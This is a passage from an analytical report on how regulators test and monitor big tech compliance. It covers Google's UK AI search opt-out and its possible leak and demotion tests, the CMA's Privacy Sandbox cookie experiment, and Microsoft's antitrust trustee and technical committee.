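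Shepard also found that ordinary results got about 2.3% more clicks when the site also appeared in AI answers. He calls this a halo effect and suggests that readers trust a site more when they see it twice. On the same rough figures, 2.3% is about 15 clicks in 28 days, too few to distinguish from chance in the totals. He found the effect strongest on the pages with the most AI visibility, which makes it more plausible. A site that opted out would lose any halo effect, but its ordinary clicks would also fall if Google slightly demoted it, and click data alone can't show which was the cause.

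His 21% is also better read as a net loss than as AI's share of clicks, because some readers may have clicked the site's ordinary result when the AI links disappeared. The number of AI clicks before the opt-out could therefore have been higher than he estimated. Publishers weighing the opt-out need the net figure, which Google's new reports don't include.

Shepard warns against applying his numbers to other sites. He had worked to get his site cited in AI answers, which may explain why it got so many clicks from them.

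Publishers who repeat the experiment could misread their own visitor data. Google now adds a tag to the web address when someone in the UK clicks through from AI Overviews or AI Mode. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's UK AI Click Tag Is Already Showing Up In Shared Links* that the tag stays in the address when people share it. If a reader posts a tagged link in a group chat, everyone who opens it looks like a visitor from Google's AI unless the publisher also checks where they came from. A publisher that has opted out could keep recording such visits for weeks and wrongly conclude that the control had failed.

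### Top Stories inside AI Overviews

Top Stories is a row of news headlines, pictures and links that Google shows for many news searches. In summer 2026, Google began placing it inside some AI Overviews. NewzDash, which sells search tracking to news publishers, looked at searches on trending news topics where Top Stories appeared. *Top Stories in AI Overviews* (Shehata, 2026) reports that the row was inside the AI Overview in 17.46% of these searches in the UK and 15.5% in the US. In the UK, the share was 31.52% for entertainment and zero for health. NewzDash never saw the row both inside and outside the AI Overview in the same search.

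The percentages may be less precise than they look. Search Engine Journal's *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* points out that NewzDash doesn't give the number of searches or their dates.

A publisher that opts out of AI features would probably also lose its place in a Top Stories row inside an AI Overview. NewzDash founder Shehata considers this very likely but had not tested it, and Google has not said what happens. Google might fill the row with other publishers or move it back to the ordinary results. In Press Gazette's *Google adds Top Stories links to many news related AI summaries*, Shehata warns that opted-out publishers may remain eligible for an ordinary Top Stories row that Google does not display.

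As a rough estimate from NewzDash's figures, a typical UK news site that opted out would lose about 17% of its Top Stories appearances for trending topics if Google never moved the row back. An entertainment site would lose nearly a third, and a health site almost none. The effect on clicks is unknown because nobody has published a comparison of the two positions. Google's new click data may not help, since Wilson-Beales notes that Google doesn't say in its help pages whether the AI report counts clicks on these headlines.

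Whether this loss counts as a penalty for opting out is debatable. The CMA describes the rule as barring Google from presenting a publisher's content differently in general search results "outside of search generative AI features". A headline in an AI Overview is inside such a feature, so on a literal reading the publisher has lost only what it agreed to give up.

But Top Stories already existed in ordinary search, and Google can show a row of headlines without using AI to rewrite articles. Opted-out publishers would lose their place only because Google had moved the row into the AI answer. If Google moved more ordinary features into AI answers, opted-out publishers would lose more each time, even with no change to the ranking system. The CMA imposed the controls partly to stop Google from pushing publishers into its AI services, and the literal reading would let Google undermine that purpose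 by redesigning the page. The CMA could deal with this by requiring Google to keep opted-out publishers' headlines in the row while excluding their articles from the AI text. It has promised to monitor changes to Google's search features and can vary the requirement.

### A test for leaks

Publishers could test part of the opt-out themselves. The following design is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

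1. A trade body recruits 100 websites. Each sets up two similar folders and publishes one page in each, containing a harmless invented fact that appears nowhere else, such as the name of an imaginary office cat.
2. Testers ask Google about each cat and replace any page that its AI answers never use. Without this step, a page might be missing from AI answers later simply because Google had never used it.
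3. A coin toss decides which of the two folders each site opts out.
4. A week later, testers in the UK ask ten differently worded questions about each page, using ordinary phones and computers. This gives 1,000 questions about opted-out pages and 1,000 about the others.
5. Someone who does not know which pages are opted out records whether each answer contains the cat's name, with or without a link.

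The delay allows for old copies in Google's systems. The testers use UK devices because the duty covers AI output shown to people in the UK. At two minutes a question, the final round would take about 67 hours.

If no answer about an opted-out page contains the right name, the 95% upper bound on the leakage rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%, by the 3/n rule. If only 60% of the answers about pages that stayed in include the name, the test probably misses about 40% of the cases where Google uses a page, and the bound rises to 0.3% / 0.6, or 0.5%.

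The bound also assumes that each question is a separate trial. A control might instead fail for a whole folder, for example because Google misread its setting. Ten questions about the same page would then add little information, and the test would amount to 100 trials, with an upper bound of 3% of folders. To get back to 0.3%, the trade body would need 1,000 opted-out folders, however many questions the testers asked about each one.

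A correct name would be a warning sign but not proof of a breach, because another site might have copied the page. The testers should search for copies first. They could also change all the cats' names a few days after the opt-out. If an AI answer gave a new name, Google must have obtained the text after the publisher withdrew it. An old name would suggest a stored copy.

This test would catch Google removing the link but repeating the content, which Shepard's experiment could not detect. It would miss subtler uses, such as consulting an opted-out page to decide which other source to trust. Questions about imaginary cats are also unlike most real searches. Publishers cannot easily find out what readers asked because, as Schwartz reported, Google's reports group AI queries by topic and withhold individual queries for privacy reasons. A skilled person with access to the retrieval logs could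 look up the same 100 pages and see whether Google had used them for real queries.

### A test for demotion

Google says it will not use the opt-out as a ranking signal elsewhere in search. To check this, a tester needs to run a different experiment, randomly assigning whole sites to opt out or stay in.

The tester should compare the sites' positions in the ordinary results rather than their clicks, because a site that opts out can lose clicks without being demoted. It loses its AI links and may also lose some of Shepard's halo effect. AI Overviews built from other sites also still appear above its ordinary results, and Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen found that AI Overviews cut publishers' clicks by about 40%, according to Radsch.

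The number of sites needed in each group is roughly

n = 16 × SD² / effect²

where SD is the standard deviation of the sites' average positions and the effect is the smallest difference the test should detect. The 16 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. These give 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which is about 15.7.

If the standard deviation is 2 positions and the tester wants to detect a drop of half a position, the calculation is 16 × 4 / 0.25, or 256 sites in each group. Halving the effect quadruples the number of sites:

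| Smallest drop to detect | Sites per group | Sites in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 16 | 32 |
| 1 position | 64 | 128 |
| 0.5 positions | 256 | 512 |
| 0.25 positions | 1,024 | 2,048 |

The tester can reduce the number of sites needed by recording each site's position before the opt-out and comparing how much the two groups change. If sites' positions before and after have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the change is 2 × 4 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.8. The tester then needs only 52 sites in each group to detect a drop of half a position. This is probably the easiest improvement, since the tester only has to start measuring earlier.

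The tester should fix the list of queries before the experiment begins, because otherwise a demotion can look like an improvement. If a site ranks 3rd for one query and 9th for another, its average position is 6. If the second result then disappears and only the first is counted, the average becomes 3. Counting a missing result as, say, 101st avoids this error, although extreme values will increase the standard deviation. Links inside AI answers should not count towards the position, because opting out removes them anyway. The tester should also repeat the queries from other countries, where the ban on penalties applies too.

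Even a large test can miss a demotion aimed at a few sites. If Google lowered 5 of the 256 opted-out sites by ten positions each, the group's average would fall by only 0.2 positions, well below the half-position drop that the test was designed to detect. The tester would also have to look for unusual drops at individual sites. A clear drop across the whole group would not prove a breach, because it could be one of the indirect effects that the CMA accepts, but it would give the CMA a good reason to demand the relevant ranking documents.

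Hundreds of sites would have to give up their AI traffic for weeks or months. Few publishers will volunteer if they expect to lose a fifth of their search clicks, as Shepard did, and those that do may have little AI traffic to lose. Random assignment still makes the comparison between volunteers fair, but the result may not apply to large newspapers.

### Why outsiders cannot settle the training question

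Publishers can also withhold articles from training and fine-tuning, but a test with imaginary cats cannot show whether Google respects that choice. When an AI answer contains a cat's name, the system may have retrieved the name from the page or learned it during training. Someone testing AI Overviews from outside cannot turn retrieval off to find out which.

Timing also makes testing difficult. Google may keep what its models have already learned, so a test would need text first published after the opt-out and a model trained after that text appeared. Outsiders may not know when Google collected a model's training data.

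Researchers use membership inference to look for signs that a model was trained on a particular text. A publisher could write 1,000 versions of a sentence, each with a different random number, and publish one chosen at random. If the model assigned a higher probability to the published version than to any of the other 999, there would be a 1 in 1,000 chance of that being a coincidence. But the tester needs the probability the model assigns to each version, and Google's search page shows only the finished answer.

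A negative result would also be weak evidence that the opt-out worked, because a model can train on a sentence once and keep no detectable trace of it. A positive result would show that the text had reached the model, but not whether it came from Google's own crawling or from an open-source dataset, which the rules allow.

Fine-tuning is harder still to observe. Google-Extended covers it, and a publisher that changes that setting sees nothing change on the search page.

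An inspector inside Google could check more directly by drawing 300 opted-out pages at random and searching for them in the training and fine-tuning data. If none appeared, the inspector could conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of opted-out pages were in the data. The inspector would have to search for matching text as well as web addresses, because copies often appear on other sites, and then trace where each match came from. Google would also need records made at the time of training to show that the data it opened for inspection was the data it had used.

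## Chrome's Privacy Sandbox and the tests designed with the CMA

The CMA lets Google design its own tests of the search opt-out, but two years earlier it helped design a test of another Google product, the Privacy Sandbox. This was a set of tools for showing and measuring advertisements in Google's Chrome browser. The test is a rare case of a regulator shaping a field test (a test of a product in ordinary use), although the Privacy Sandbox was not an AI product and Google proposed it voluntarily. Chrome switched off third-party cookies for about 1% of its traffic, and Google and its rivals measured the effect on the same randomly chosen browsers.

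In January 2020 Google said that, to protect privacy, it would remove third-party cookies from Chrome within two years and offer its own tools as a replacement. A cookie is a small piece of information that a website stores in a visitor's browser. A third-party cookie comes from a site other than the one the person is visiting, usually because the page contains another company's advertisement or button. An advertising firm with cookies on thousands of sites can tell that someone reading the news today looked at running shoes yesterday, and can bid more to show that person an ad.

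Google's advertising rivals depended on third-party cookies, while Google could still learn about people through its own services. The CMA opened an investigation in January 2021, after complaints from a group now called the Movement for an Open Web and others. It closed the case on 11 February 2022 by accepting binding commitments from Google, without ruling on whether the company had broken the law. The CMA's *Decision to accept commitments offered by Google* (2022) explains that Google was still designing the tools, so their effect on competition would depend on choices it had yet to make. The CMA thought rivals were worried partly because they did not know how Google would compare the design options or what its evidence showed. It attributed their distrust of Google's stated intentions partly to Google's commercial incentives and the lack of independent scrutiny.

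### What Google promised

The CMA's *Google Commitments Offer* (2022) required Google to seek the CMA's agreement on the design of any significant test. If they disagreed, the CMA could specify its own parameters and reopen the investigation if Google had not accepted them within 20 working days. Google also had to publish the results of important tests, with enough detail about the data and method for other firms to judge them. It could run further tests of its own design but had to tell the CMA beforehand, which made it harder to run several and reveal only the best one.

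Before removing the cookies, Google had to notify the CMA and then wait at least 60 days, or 120 if the CMA asked. During this standstill the CMA could raise any remaining concerns. If Google did not resolve them, the CMA could resume its investigation and order Google to delay the removal while it investigated. Browser makers can normally remove a feature with a routine update, but the standstill gave Google a strong reason to produce convincing evidence first.

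The commitments also listed the effects Google had to consider, including those on competition, publishers' revenue and users' privacy. They did not set a maximum acceptable loss of revenue, so the tests had no pass mark.

### The trustee and its technical expert

Some of Google's promises concerned conduct that outsiders could not see. Google promised not to favour its own advertising business when designing the tools. Once the cookies had gone, it would stop using Chrome browsing history, or data from its customers' Google Analytics accounts, to track people for advertising.

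A monitoring trustee checked these promises. Google chose ING Bank as the trustee and paid it, but the CMA could refuse the choice. The CMA (2022) approved it on 23 March 2022. ING then chose S-RM, a risk consultancy, as its technical expert, and the CMA approved that appointment in October, according to Mills & Reeve's *Latest on Google's plans to replace third party cookies*. The commitments do not mention the expert's fees, which Google presumably paid through ING's bill.

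In *The path forward with the Privacy Sandbox*, Google promised the trustee "the access and technical expertise needed to ensure compliance". According to the outline of its quarterly reports, ING, as trustee, was to review the logs showing who had opened the restricted datasets and list every access by Google's advertising systems or related staff, with the reason. It was also to review Google's records of key design decisions and check whether Chrome and advertising staff followed the rules on contact with each other. The CMA said S-RM would mainly analyse how data moved inside Google's systems and whether the technical access controls were sound.

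Google had to send the CMA any information it gave ING for these reports, so the trustee was not the only outsider who could see the evidence. But most of it was records Google kept about itself. The outline does not mention interviews, so it is unclear how freely ING could question Google's engineers.

The inspection was slow, and in April 2024, two years after ING's appointment, the CMA (2024) still had questions about Google's internal data controls. It wanted the protections fully in place well before Google removed third-party cookies, and it planned further checks on how Google made decisions at key points. It nevertheless rated Google compliant with every part of the commitments. ING reported no breaches over the following six months, according to the CMA (2024).

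This clean record is weak evidence about Google's use of data. The promises on browsing history and Analytics applied only once Chrome stopped supporting third-party cookies. It never did, so ING and S-RM were inspecting controls that Google was preparing for later. Google's promise not to favour its own business applied from the start, but a biased design decision is harder to find in a log than unauthorised access to a dataset.

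ING's mandate did not cover the experiment on Chrome users. The CMA dealt with Google about that directly.

### Four groups of browsers

The experiment covered three tools. Protected Audience let an advertiser reach people who had visited its site, by running part of the ad auction inside the browser. Topics gave advertisers a few of a person's broad interests, such as "Arts & Entertainment", which Chrome inferred from recent browsing. Attribution Reporting let advertisers measure whether their ads had led to purchases, with random noise added to the figures to protect individuals.

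The CMA decided against a single industry-wide test, as the CMA's *Google's Privacy Sandbox commitments* (2023) explains, because it wanted firms to test the tools within their own businesses. Its guidance of June 2023 proposed two experimental designs, and Google built both into Chrome. Chrome sorted randomly chosen browsers into groups and gave each a label that advertising firms could read. The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) gives the size of each group:

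| Group | Share of Chrome traffic | Third-party cookies | Privacy Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 | 1% | On | On, but testers were to bid without it |
| Treatment, first design | 7.5% | On, but testers were to ignore them | On |
| Treatment, second design | 0.75% | Off | On |
| Control 2 | 0.25% | Off | Off |

The labels for the first design became available in November 2023. Chrome began switching off cookies for the second design on 4 January 2024, according to Google's *Testing FAQ*.

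Comparing the treatment group with Control 1 shows the overall effect of Google's plan. Comparing it with Control 2, in which the cookies are removed without replacement, shows how much the new tools help. In Google's own test, for example, advertisers' spending through Google Ads fell by 11% with the Privacy Sandbox and by about 21% without it. The tools therefore recovered about 10 of the 21 percentage points, or roughly 48% of the loss.

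In the first design, only the testers ignored the cookies. Other bidders could still see that a person had been looking at running shoes, and could use that information to outbid a tester. The test could therefore exaggerate how much a tester would lose if every bidder lost the cookies. In the second design, Chrome removed the cookies for every bidder, which was closer to Google's plan but left much less traffic to study. Google had kept the groups small because larger ones might have disrupted websites and raised their costs. The CMA gave most weight to the second design.

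In its guidance, the CMA asked firms to report revenue per impression (one showing of an ad), the delay in loading ads, and confidence intervals. Firms also had to say which ad formats, countries and types of campaign they had tested, according to Linklaters' *Testing how the third party cookie will crumble*. A second guidance note, the CMA's *Quantitative testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox technologies* (2023), explained how to use the labels. The CMA advised firms not to let advertisers choose between the treatment and control groups. But it let each firm pick the measures that suited its business, which made it easier for firms to take part but harder to compare their results.

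### Random browsers and self-selected firms

Random assignment should have made the treatment and control groups alike on average. Google checked this by comparing the groups on measures such as the share of users in the UK and median browsing time. The CMA found no differences large enough to matter, but Google had supplied the analysis.

Google's experiment excluded users of company-managed browsers and anyone who already blocked third-party cookies. It excluded them from every group, so the comparison remained fair. But removing the cookies would not affect people who already block them, so applying the results to all Chrome users would overstate the damage.

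The firms chose whether to take part. Besides Google, 24 firms reported to the CMA, and 23 of them submitted test results. Google paid grants to some testers on condition that they sent their results to the CMA. The grants probably increased participation. The CMA saw little risk that they would distort the results, because payment did not depend on what a firm did or found.

The CMA thought it more likely than not that the advertisers keenest to take part were those most worried about losing cookies. If so, this selection made the average loss in the tests larger than it would be for advertisers in general. Randomising the browsers could not correct this, because firms that never joined had no results in either group.

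Low participation by firms also affected the treatment group. Anyone could bid for ad space in Control 1 without new software, but many firms had not made the investment needed to buy or sell through the Privacy Sandbox, so the treatment group had less ad space for sale and fewer bidders. Its users were a fair sample, but its market was probably smaller than the one that would have developed if Google had removed the cookies for everyone. The experiment therefore gave a reasonably good estimate of the effect on these browsers in early 2024, but a much less certain one of the effect of a full release.

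### What the testers found

Google ran its main test from January to March 2024. Criteo, an advertising company that specialises in showing people products they have already looked at, ran its own from 18 March to 12 May, according to MediaPost's *IAB Tech Lab*. It included 18,000 advertisers and 1,200 publishers, as PPC Land's *Criteo's testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox raises concerns about publisher revenue* reports. The main results compare browsers with only the Privacy Sandbox to browsers with cookies:

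| Tester | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Advertisers' spending through Display & Video 360 | −14% |
| Google | Publishers' revenue per impression, Google Ad Manager | −27% |
| Google | Publishers' revenue per impression, AdSense | −15% |
| Criteo | Publishers' revenue from Criteo, where the Privacy Sandbox was ready | −60% |
| Ten testers on the selling side | Publishers' revenue per impression, median | −30% |

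Criteo's estimate of publishers' lost revenue rises to 78% when it includes publishers that were not ready for the Privacy Sandbox. Digiday reports that Criteo put adoption among publishers below 55%. The figures are consistent, because if about 55% of the ad space was available and earned 40% of its former revenue, publishers would keep 0.55 × 0.40, or 22%, of their former revenue and lose 78%.

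Google objected that a single buyer could not represent the experience of publishers, who sell to dozens, according to *Cookieless Newsroom*, a timeline by the advertising firm RTB House. This is a fair criticism of the 60% figure, since another buyer may take the ad space that Criteo no longer wants. But the ten sell-side testers dealt with many buyers, and all of them saw revenue per impression fall, by about 20% to 50%.

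Revenue per impression also leaves out part of the loss, because most testers showed fewer ads without cookies. If a publisher earned 30% less per ad and showed 14% fewer ads, its total revenue would fall by about 40% (1 − 0.70 × 0.86). The three testers who reported comparable figures for total revenue found that it fell by 43%, 58% and 74%.

Index Exchange, which runs ad auctions for publishers, found that prices were 36% lower on ad space with neither cookies nor the Privacy Sandbox. Digiday also reports that Index Exchange's Privacy Sandbox auctions were 28% slower. Criteo found that ads took more than twice as long to load.

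The academics Shunto Kobayashi, Garrett Johnson and Zhengrong Gu worked with an advertising firm and found that Protected Audience recovered a little under half of the clicks that advertisers lost without cookies. The CMA judged that, overall, it recovered no more than half of the total losses. Topics helped very little.

The results partly support the CMA's original concern that Google would suffer less than its rivals. With Attribution Reporting, Google's count of purchases was off by more than a fifth for 15% of search campaigns and 25% of YouTube campaigns. For ads on other companies' websites, the count was off by that much for over two-thirds of click-based campaigns on two of the three products Google tested. The CMA, which published only ranges, put the revenue loss at 0–10% for Google's search ads and 10–20% for YouTube. YouTube's loss was similar to that of some rivals, so Google's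 advantage was mainly in search. Google argued that the tests were too different to compare. The CMA reasonably replied that the differences in method were small relative to the gap in the results.

Criteo also reported that Google Ad Manager's share of its spending rose from 23% to 83% in the treatment group, but few competing services were ready to handle Protected Audience at scale. The CMA thought such a large shift would have been unlikely if the tools had come into wider use.

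### Errors in both directions

Low adoption probably made the losses look too large, but other faults made them look too small. Some ad-selling services failed to pass on Chrome's labels, and more labels went missing from the control group than from the treatment group. If publishers earned £100 from Control 1 and £40 from an equally large treatment group, but a third of the Control 1 revenue lost its label, a tester would compare £40 with £67 and report a fall of 40% instead of 60%. Criteo, which corrected for missing labels, estimated that they could make publishers' revenue in the treatment group look about 50% higher, relative to the control group, than it was, as in this example.

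Slow loading caused a similar error. Some ads in the treatment group never appeared because readers left before the ads loaded. A tester who divided revenue by the number of ads shown would miss these failures. After correcting for this, Kobayashi, Johnson and Gu found that Protected Audience recovered about 3% of publishers' revenue per impression, compared with about 11% in Google's data. Without the correction, their result was close to Google's.

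The tests also didn't fully remove the effects of cookies. Some sellers used their own records to recognise people whose cookies Chrome had blocked. Many bidding models had been trained on years of cookie data, and firms had too little experimental traffic to train new ones from scratch. Both problems probably made the results understate how hard it would be to operate without cookies.

If a campaign performed badly in the treatment group, advertisers could also move its budget to the vast majority of Chrome traffic that still had cookies. They could not have done this if Chrome had removed cookies for everyone. Some testers prevented it by spending the same amount on each group, but then they could no longer measure whether advertisers wanted to spend less without cookies. The CMA could not remove these biases and treated the results as a rough "snapshot" of the period from late 2023 to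 mid-2024.

Small samples were also a problem for smaller firms. Purchases are rare compared with views. For two of the firms on the buying side, the CMA could mostly tell only whether a figure rose or fell.

The testers also had something to gain. Google wanted the tools to look adequate, and its headline results, like those of many rivals, excluded traffic that the tools could not yet handle. The CMA obtained Google's figures without the exclusions, and several were worse. Criteo made its money from the kind of advertising that cookies support, and was asking Google to change the tools. Its *Privacy Sandbox Testing Results Show Shortfalls to Meet CMA Requirements* measured the Privacy Sandbox against a maximum revenue loss of 5%, which it described as Google's own goal.

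These conflicting interests make the shared finding more convincing. Google had a strong incentive to report a small loss, yet its own test showed publishers losing 15% to 27% of their revenue per impression. The exact size of the loss is uncertain, but Google, its competitors and academics all found that it was substantial.

### Google keeps the cookies

In April 2024 Google and the CMA agreed to delay the removal of third-party cookies, and Google now hoped to begin in early 2025. On 22 July, the day it published its main test results, Google announced that it would instead ask Chrome users whether to keep the cookies. The CMA thought this could still harm competition and began discussing changes to the commitments. On 22 April 2025 Google dropped the planned prompt, and two weeks later it asked the CMA to release it from the commitments.

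The CMA published its summary of the tests on 13 June 2025, almost a year after the deadline for firms to submit their results. By then Google had abandoned the plan that the tests were meant to inform.

All 15 respondents to the CMA's consultation opposed releasing Google from its commitments. Some feared that Google would change its mind again, or restrict tracking in another way, for example by encouraging more people to use Chrome's private browsing mode. The CMA (2025) replied that it had no evidence of any such plan, and that its concerns had depended on Google removing the cookies. It released Google on 17 October 2025, more than two years before the commitments would have expired. The same day, Google announced that it was retiring all three of the tools it had tested.

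### What the supervision achieved

The CMA says its oversight ensured that Google developed the Privacy Sandbox without favouring its own advertising business. Outsiders cannot easily verify this, because the industry never had to rely on the tools. In April 2024 the CMA was still worried that the tools might strengthen Google Ad Manager, which handled more than 90% of the display ads served in the UK, and that Google would keep too much control over their development.

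The evidence from the experiment is a clearer achievement. Before the experiment, publishers had only Google's assurances and its rivals' warnings. The labels let competitors test Google's product on the same random groups of browsers that Google used, and publish their results without its permission. The CMA could then compare those results with Google's and ask for the missing data. By contrast, the public learned little from the trustee's inspections beyond the trustee's statement that it had found no breach.

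The commitments also kept Google from removing the cookies before anyone had measured the effect. If the original timetable had held, publishers would have learned how well the tools worked only by losing revenue. It is not known whether the measurements changed Google's mind. The results and a new plan were published on the same day, but that does not prove that one led to the other.

Several of Google's rivals put substantial resources into testing and adapting to tools that Google then withdrew, and they may be less willing to volunteer next time. A regulator that wants outside firms to test a control might therefore have to make the regulated company cover their costs, and publish the results early enough to affect the decision.

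## Microsoft's trustee, technical committee and missing choice screen

Google had agreed to the trustee that inspected its records in the Privacy Sandbox case. In 2004 the European Commission tried to impose a trustee on Microsoft without the company's agreement, and three years later a court struck down most of his powers. Over about a decade, authorities checked Microsoft's compliance in three different ways:

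| | EU trustee | US technical committee | EU browser choice screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Microsoft owed | Technical documents for makers of rival servers | Much the same | A screen offering rival browsers |
| Who checked | A computer scientist with two advisers | Three software experts and their staff | Mainly Microsoft, which reported to the Commission |
| Who paid | Microsoft, until the court ruled against this | Microsoft | Microsoft |

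### A trustee for technical documents

Office computers exchange messages with servers, which log people in, store files and manage printers. In March 2004 the Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominant position, partly by withholding the information that rival servers needed to exchange these messages with Windows. It fined Microsoft more than €497 million and ordered it to disclose the information.

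Microsoft could easily hand over thousands of pages of unusable documentation. For example, a document might explain how to request a file but omit the reply Windows sends when someone else has the file open. A programmer could follow every instruction and still produce a server that freezes when two people want the same spreadsheet. Commission officials could see that a document existed, but they needed a specialist to tell them whether it was complete.

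In 2005 the Commission appointed Neil Barrett, a computer science professor, as trustee, and he hired two technical advisers, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *EC Eases Scrutiny in 2004 Microsoft Antitrust Case* (2009). Barrett assessed whether a programming team could use the documents for a real project and concluded that it could not. The Commission drew on his findings when it threatened Microsoft with daily fines in December 2005. In July 2006 it fined the company €280.5 million for still not supplying complete and accurate information.

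### Why the court objected

Microsoft had already appealed against the 2004 decision, including the plan for a trustee. It accepted that the Commission could take technical advice. Agence Europe's *Fine imposed on Microsoft and role of independent monitoring trustee debated* reports that Microsoft objected to a footnote saying that the trustee would be "proactive" as well as "reactive". A reactive trustee answers the Commission's questions, while a proactive one looks for breaches himself. Microsoft argued that this would make him an independent investigator, although EU law gave investigative powers only to the Commission and national authorities.

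On 17 September 2007, in case T-201/04, the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) upheld most of the Commission's decision but annulled parts of the trustee arrangement because they had "no legal basis in Community law", in the words of its press release (Court of First Instance, 2007). The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4.3.2009* (2009) quotes the main passages of the judgment. The Commission had wanted the trustee to have access to Microsoft's documents, premises, employees and source code, independently of the Commission. The court held that this went "far beyond" hiring an outside expert to advise on an investigation, and that the Commission could not delegate its powers of investigation. It also found no rule that allowed the Commission to make Microsoft pay for the monitoring.

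The proactive role was probably the most useful part of the arrangement, because the Commission cannot ask about a defect it does not suspect. After the ruling, the Commission could still investigate with an expert's help, but it had to use its own powers to get the evidence. The court objected to the source of the trustee's powers, so the ruling casts no doubt on Barrett's technical findings.

The Commission reimbursed Microsoft for everything it had spent on the trustee and paid for his later work from the EU budget. It abolished the post in March 2009. In its formal decision, the Commission explained that the arrangement no longer fitted public procurement rules and that it could get advice of similar quality by hiring experts when needed. In a public statement quoted by Redmond Channel Partner, it also mentioned changes in Microsoft's behaviour and the greater scope for other companies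 to sue in national courts. Neither explanation suggests that the trustee had done his job badly.

Authorities can avoid the legal problem by getting the company's consent, as the CMA did with Google, or by having the legislature grant the powers beforehand, as the UK did for skilled persons in its 2024 Act.

### Three engineers with the source code

A US court settled a similar problem in November 2002, in a case brought by the Department of Justice and a group of states. The judgment required Microsoft to license its communications protocols, the rules Windows computers follow when they exchange messages with Microsoft's servers. A technical committee of three experts in software design and programming helped enforce the judgment.

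The plaintiffs chose one member of the technical committee, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Anyone who had recently worked for Microsoft or a competitor was ineligible. The US Department of Justice's *US v Microsoft Corporation Settlement Information* names the members as Harry Saal, Franklin Fite and Edward Stritter, whom the plaintiffs asked the court to reappoint in 2005. Microsoft paid the committee and provided an office on its campus. The members could study Windows source code and interview Microsoft's staff.

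This access was similar to what the Commission had wanted for its trustee, but here Microsoft had accepted it in a settlement and a court had approved it. The settlement also barred the plaintiffs from using the committee's findings as evidence in enforcement proceedings and barred committee members from testifying, so the plaintiffs would have to prove any breach the committee discovered by other means. These limits may have made Microsoft's engineers more willing to talk, but they also made the committee less of a threat.

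Reading the source code helps an expert check whether a document is accurate, but it helps less in checking whether the document is usable, because someone who already knows how Windows behaves may fill a gap without noticing it. A better test of usability is to have programmers build working software from the document alone, because they will get stuck wherever a necessary step is missing.

By late 2005 the plaintiffs thought Microsoft had significantly improved its documents, but they still doubted that licensees could build from them. The February 2006 status report in *United States of America et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2006) describes two projects that the committee took on in response. In the first, engineers would spend a year building a prototype for every task the documents covered. The second, a validation project, was also meant to ensure that the documents were complete,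 accurate and usable. Craig Hunt, the technical expert for a group of states led by California, worked with the committee on both.

Testing with a prototype can miss errors in the descriptions of messages that the prototype never sends or receives. Testers can look for these errors by recording the traffic between two Windows machines and comparing each message with its description. However, the recording contains only the messages sent while it was being made. If a server sends a particular warning only when its disk is full, the testers will not see the warning unless they fill the disk.

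### What a count of defects measures

The committee and Microsoft tracked each problem as a "technical documentation issue", or TDI, and Microsoft struggled to fix them. In its May 2006 report to the court, the US Department of Justice recalled the plaintiffs' concern that Microsoft could not turn the committee's work into better documents quickly enough. Microsoft had offered to let licensees read its Windows server source code at no extra cost, which the plaintiffs called constructive. The source code is complete, but a licensee may have to search a huge program for one rule about file requests.

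Microsoft then rewrote the documents to an agreed specification. In a later status report, the US Department of Justice said the plaintiffs would judge the rewrite by whether it resolved a substantial majority of the old TDIs. The committee would also build prototypes from the new documents to see whether new TDIs were less serious and arose at a substantially lower rate. The plaintiffs therefore chose their measures before they had the results, although "substantial" is not a precise threshold.

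The work continued through 2007. In April, the committee planned to share its testing tool with Microsoft, according to the status report in *United States of America et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2007). Sharing it should have helped Microsoft find problems earlier, but Microsoft could also have fixed only the defects the tool detected. That risk is smaller if the testers also do work the tool does not, such as building prototypes.

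Later that year, the committee's preliminary view was that new batches of rewritten documents were as good as an earlier batch. According to the next report in *United States of America et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2007), the plaintiffs would not draw final conclusions until the committee had done significant further testing. Microsoft was keeping up with new TDIs, but it was also writing documents for Longhorn, a forthcoming version of Windows, so the documentation the committee had to check kept changing.

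By 2009 the committee had moved its engineers from the prototype and validation projects to reading the documents directly, and they began finding defects faster, even though the documents had not become worse. The number of defects found depends on the testers' effort and method as well as the quality of the documents. An authority that watched only the monthly total might have blamed Microsoft when the committee searched better, or praised it when the committee did less work.

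One way to estimate how many defects remain is to have two teams search separately. For example, suppose one team finds 30 defects, the other finds 20, and 12 are the same. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it finds 40% of all defects, its 20 imply a total of 50, since

30 × 20 / 12 = 50.

Together the teams have found 38 different defects (30 + 20 − 12), so about 12 remain. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the teams work independently and that every defect is equally easy to find. In practice, some defects are hard for both teams to find, so the teams find the same easy ones and the estimate is too low.

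The slow repairs kept Microsoft under supervision much longer than planned. The judgment was due to expire in autumn 2007. Channel Insider's *Court Asked to Modify Final Judgement Against Microsoft* reports that in 2006 the plaintiffs asked for two more years because of the trouble with the documents, with an option to continue until November 2012. Microsoft agreed not to oppose the longer extension if the Department of Justice requested it. The judgment expired on 12 May 2011, eight and a half years after it began.

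Even the last stage was slow. The parties agreed on milestones to avoid surprises in the final months, and the committee concentrated on defects that had been open for more than 180 days. The US Department of Justice said both sides found this very time-consuming. At a hearing four months before the end, the judge still described the documents as the key issue.

The committee's experience is good evidence that experts who try to use something find faults its maker has missed. It also suggests that an authority should plan for repairs as well as tests, since Microsoft took years to correct the faults. It does not show that the documents restored competition. That depended on whether rivals wanted to build competing servers and could sell them, which even perfect documents would not have guaranteed.

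### Fourteen months without a screen

The Commission's next remedy seemed far easier to check. The Commission was concerned that including Internet Explorer in Windows gave the browser an advantage over its rivals. In December 2009 it accepted Microsoft's promise to show European Windows users a screen for choosing a browser, and made the promise binding until 2014. Microsoft began rolling out the screen through Windows Update in February 2010, according to Datamation's *Microsoft Pays Hefty Fine for Violating EU Browser Choice*.

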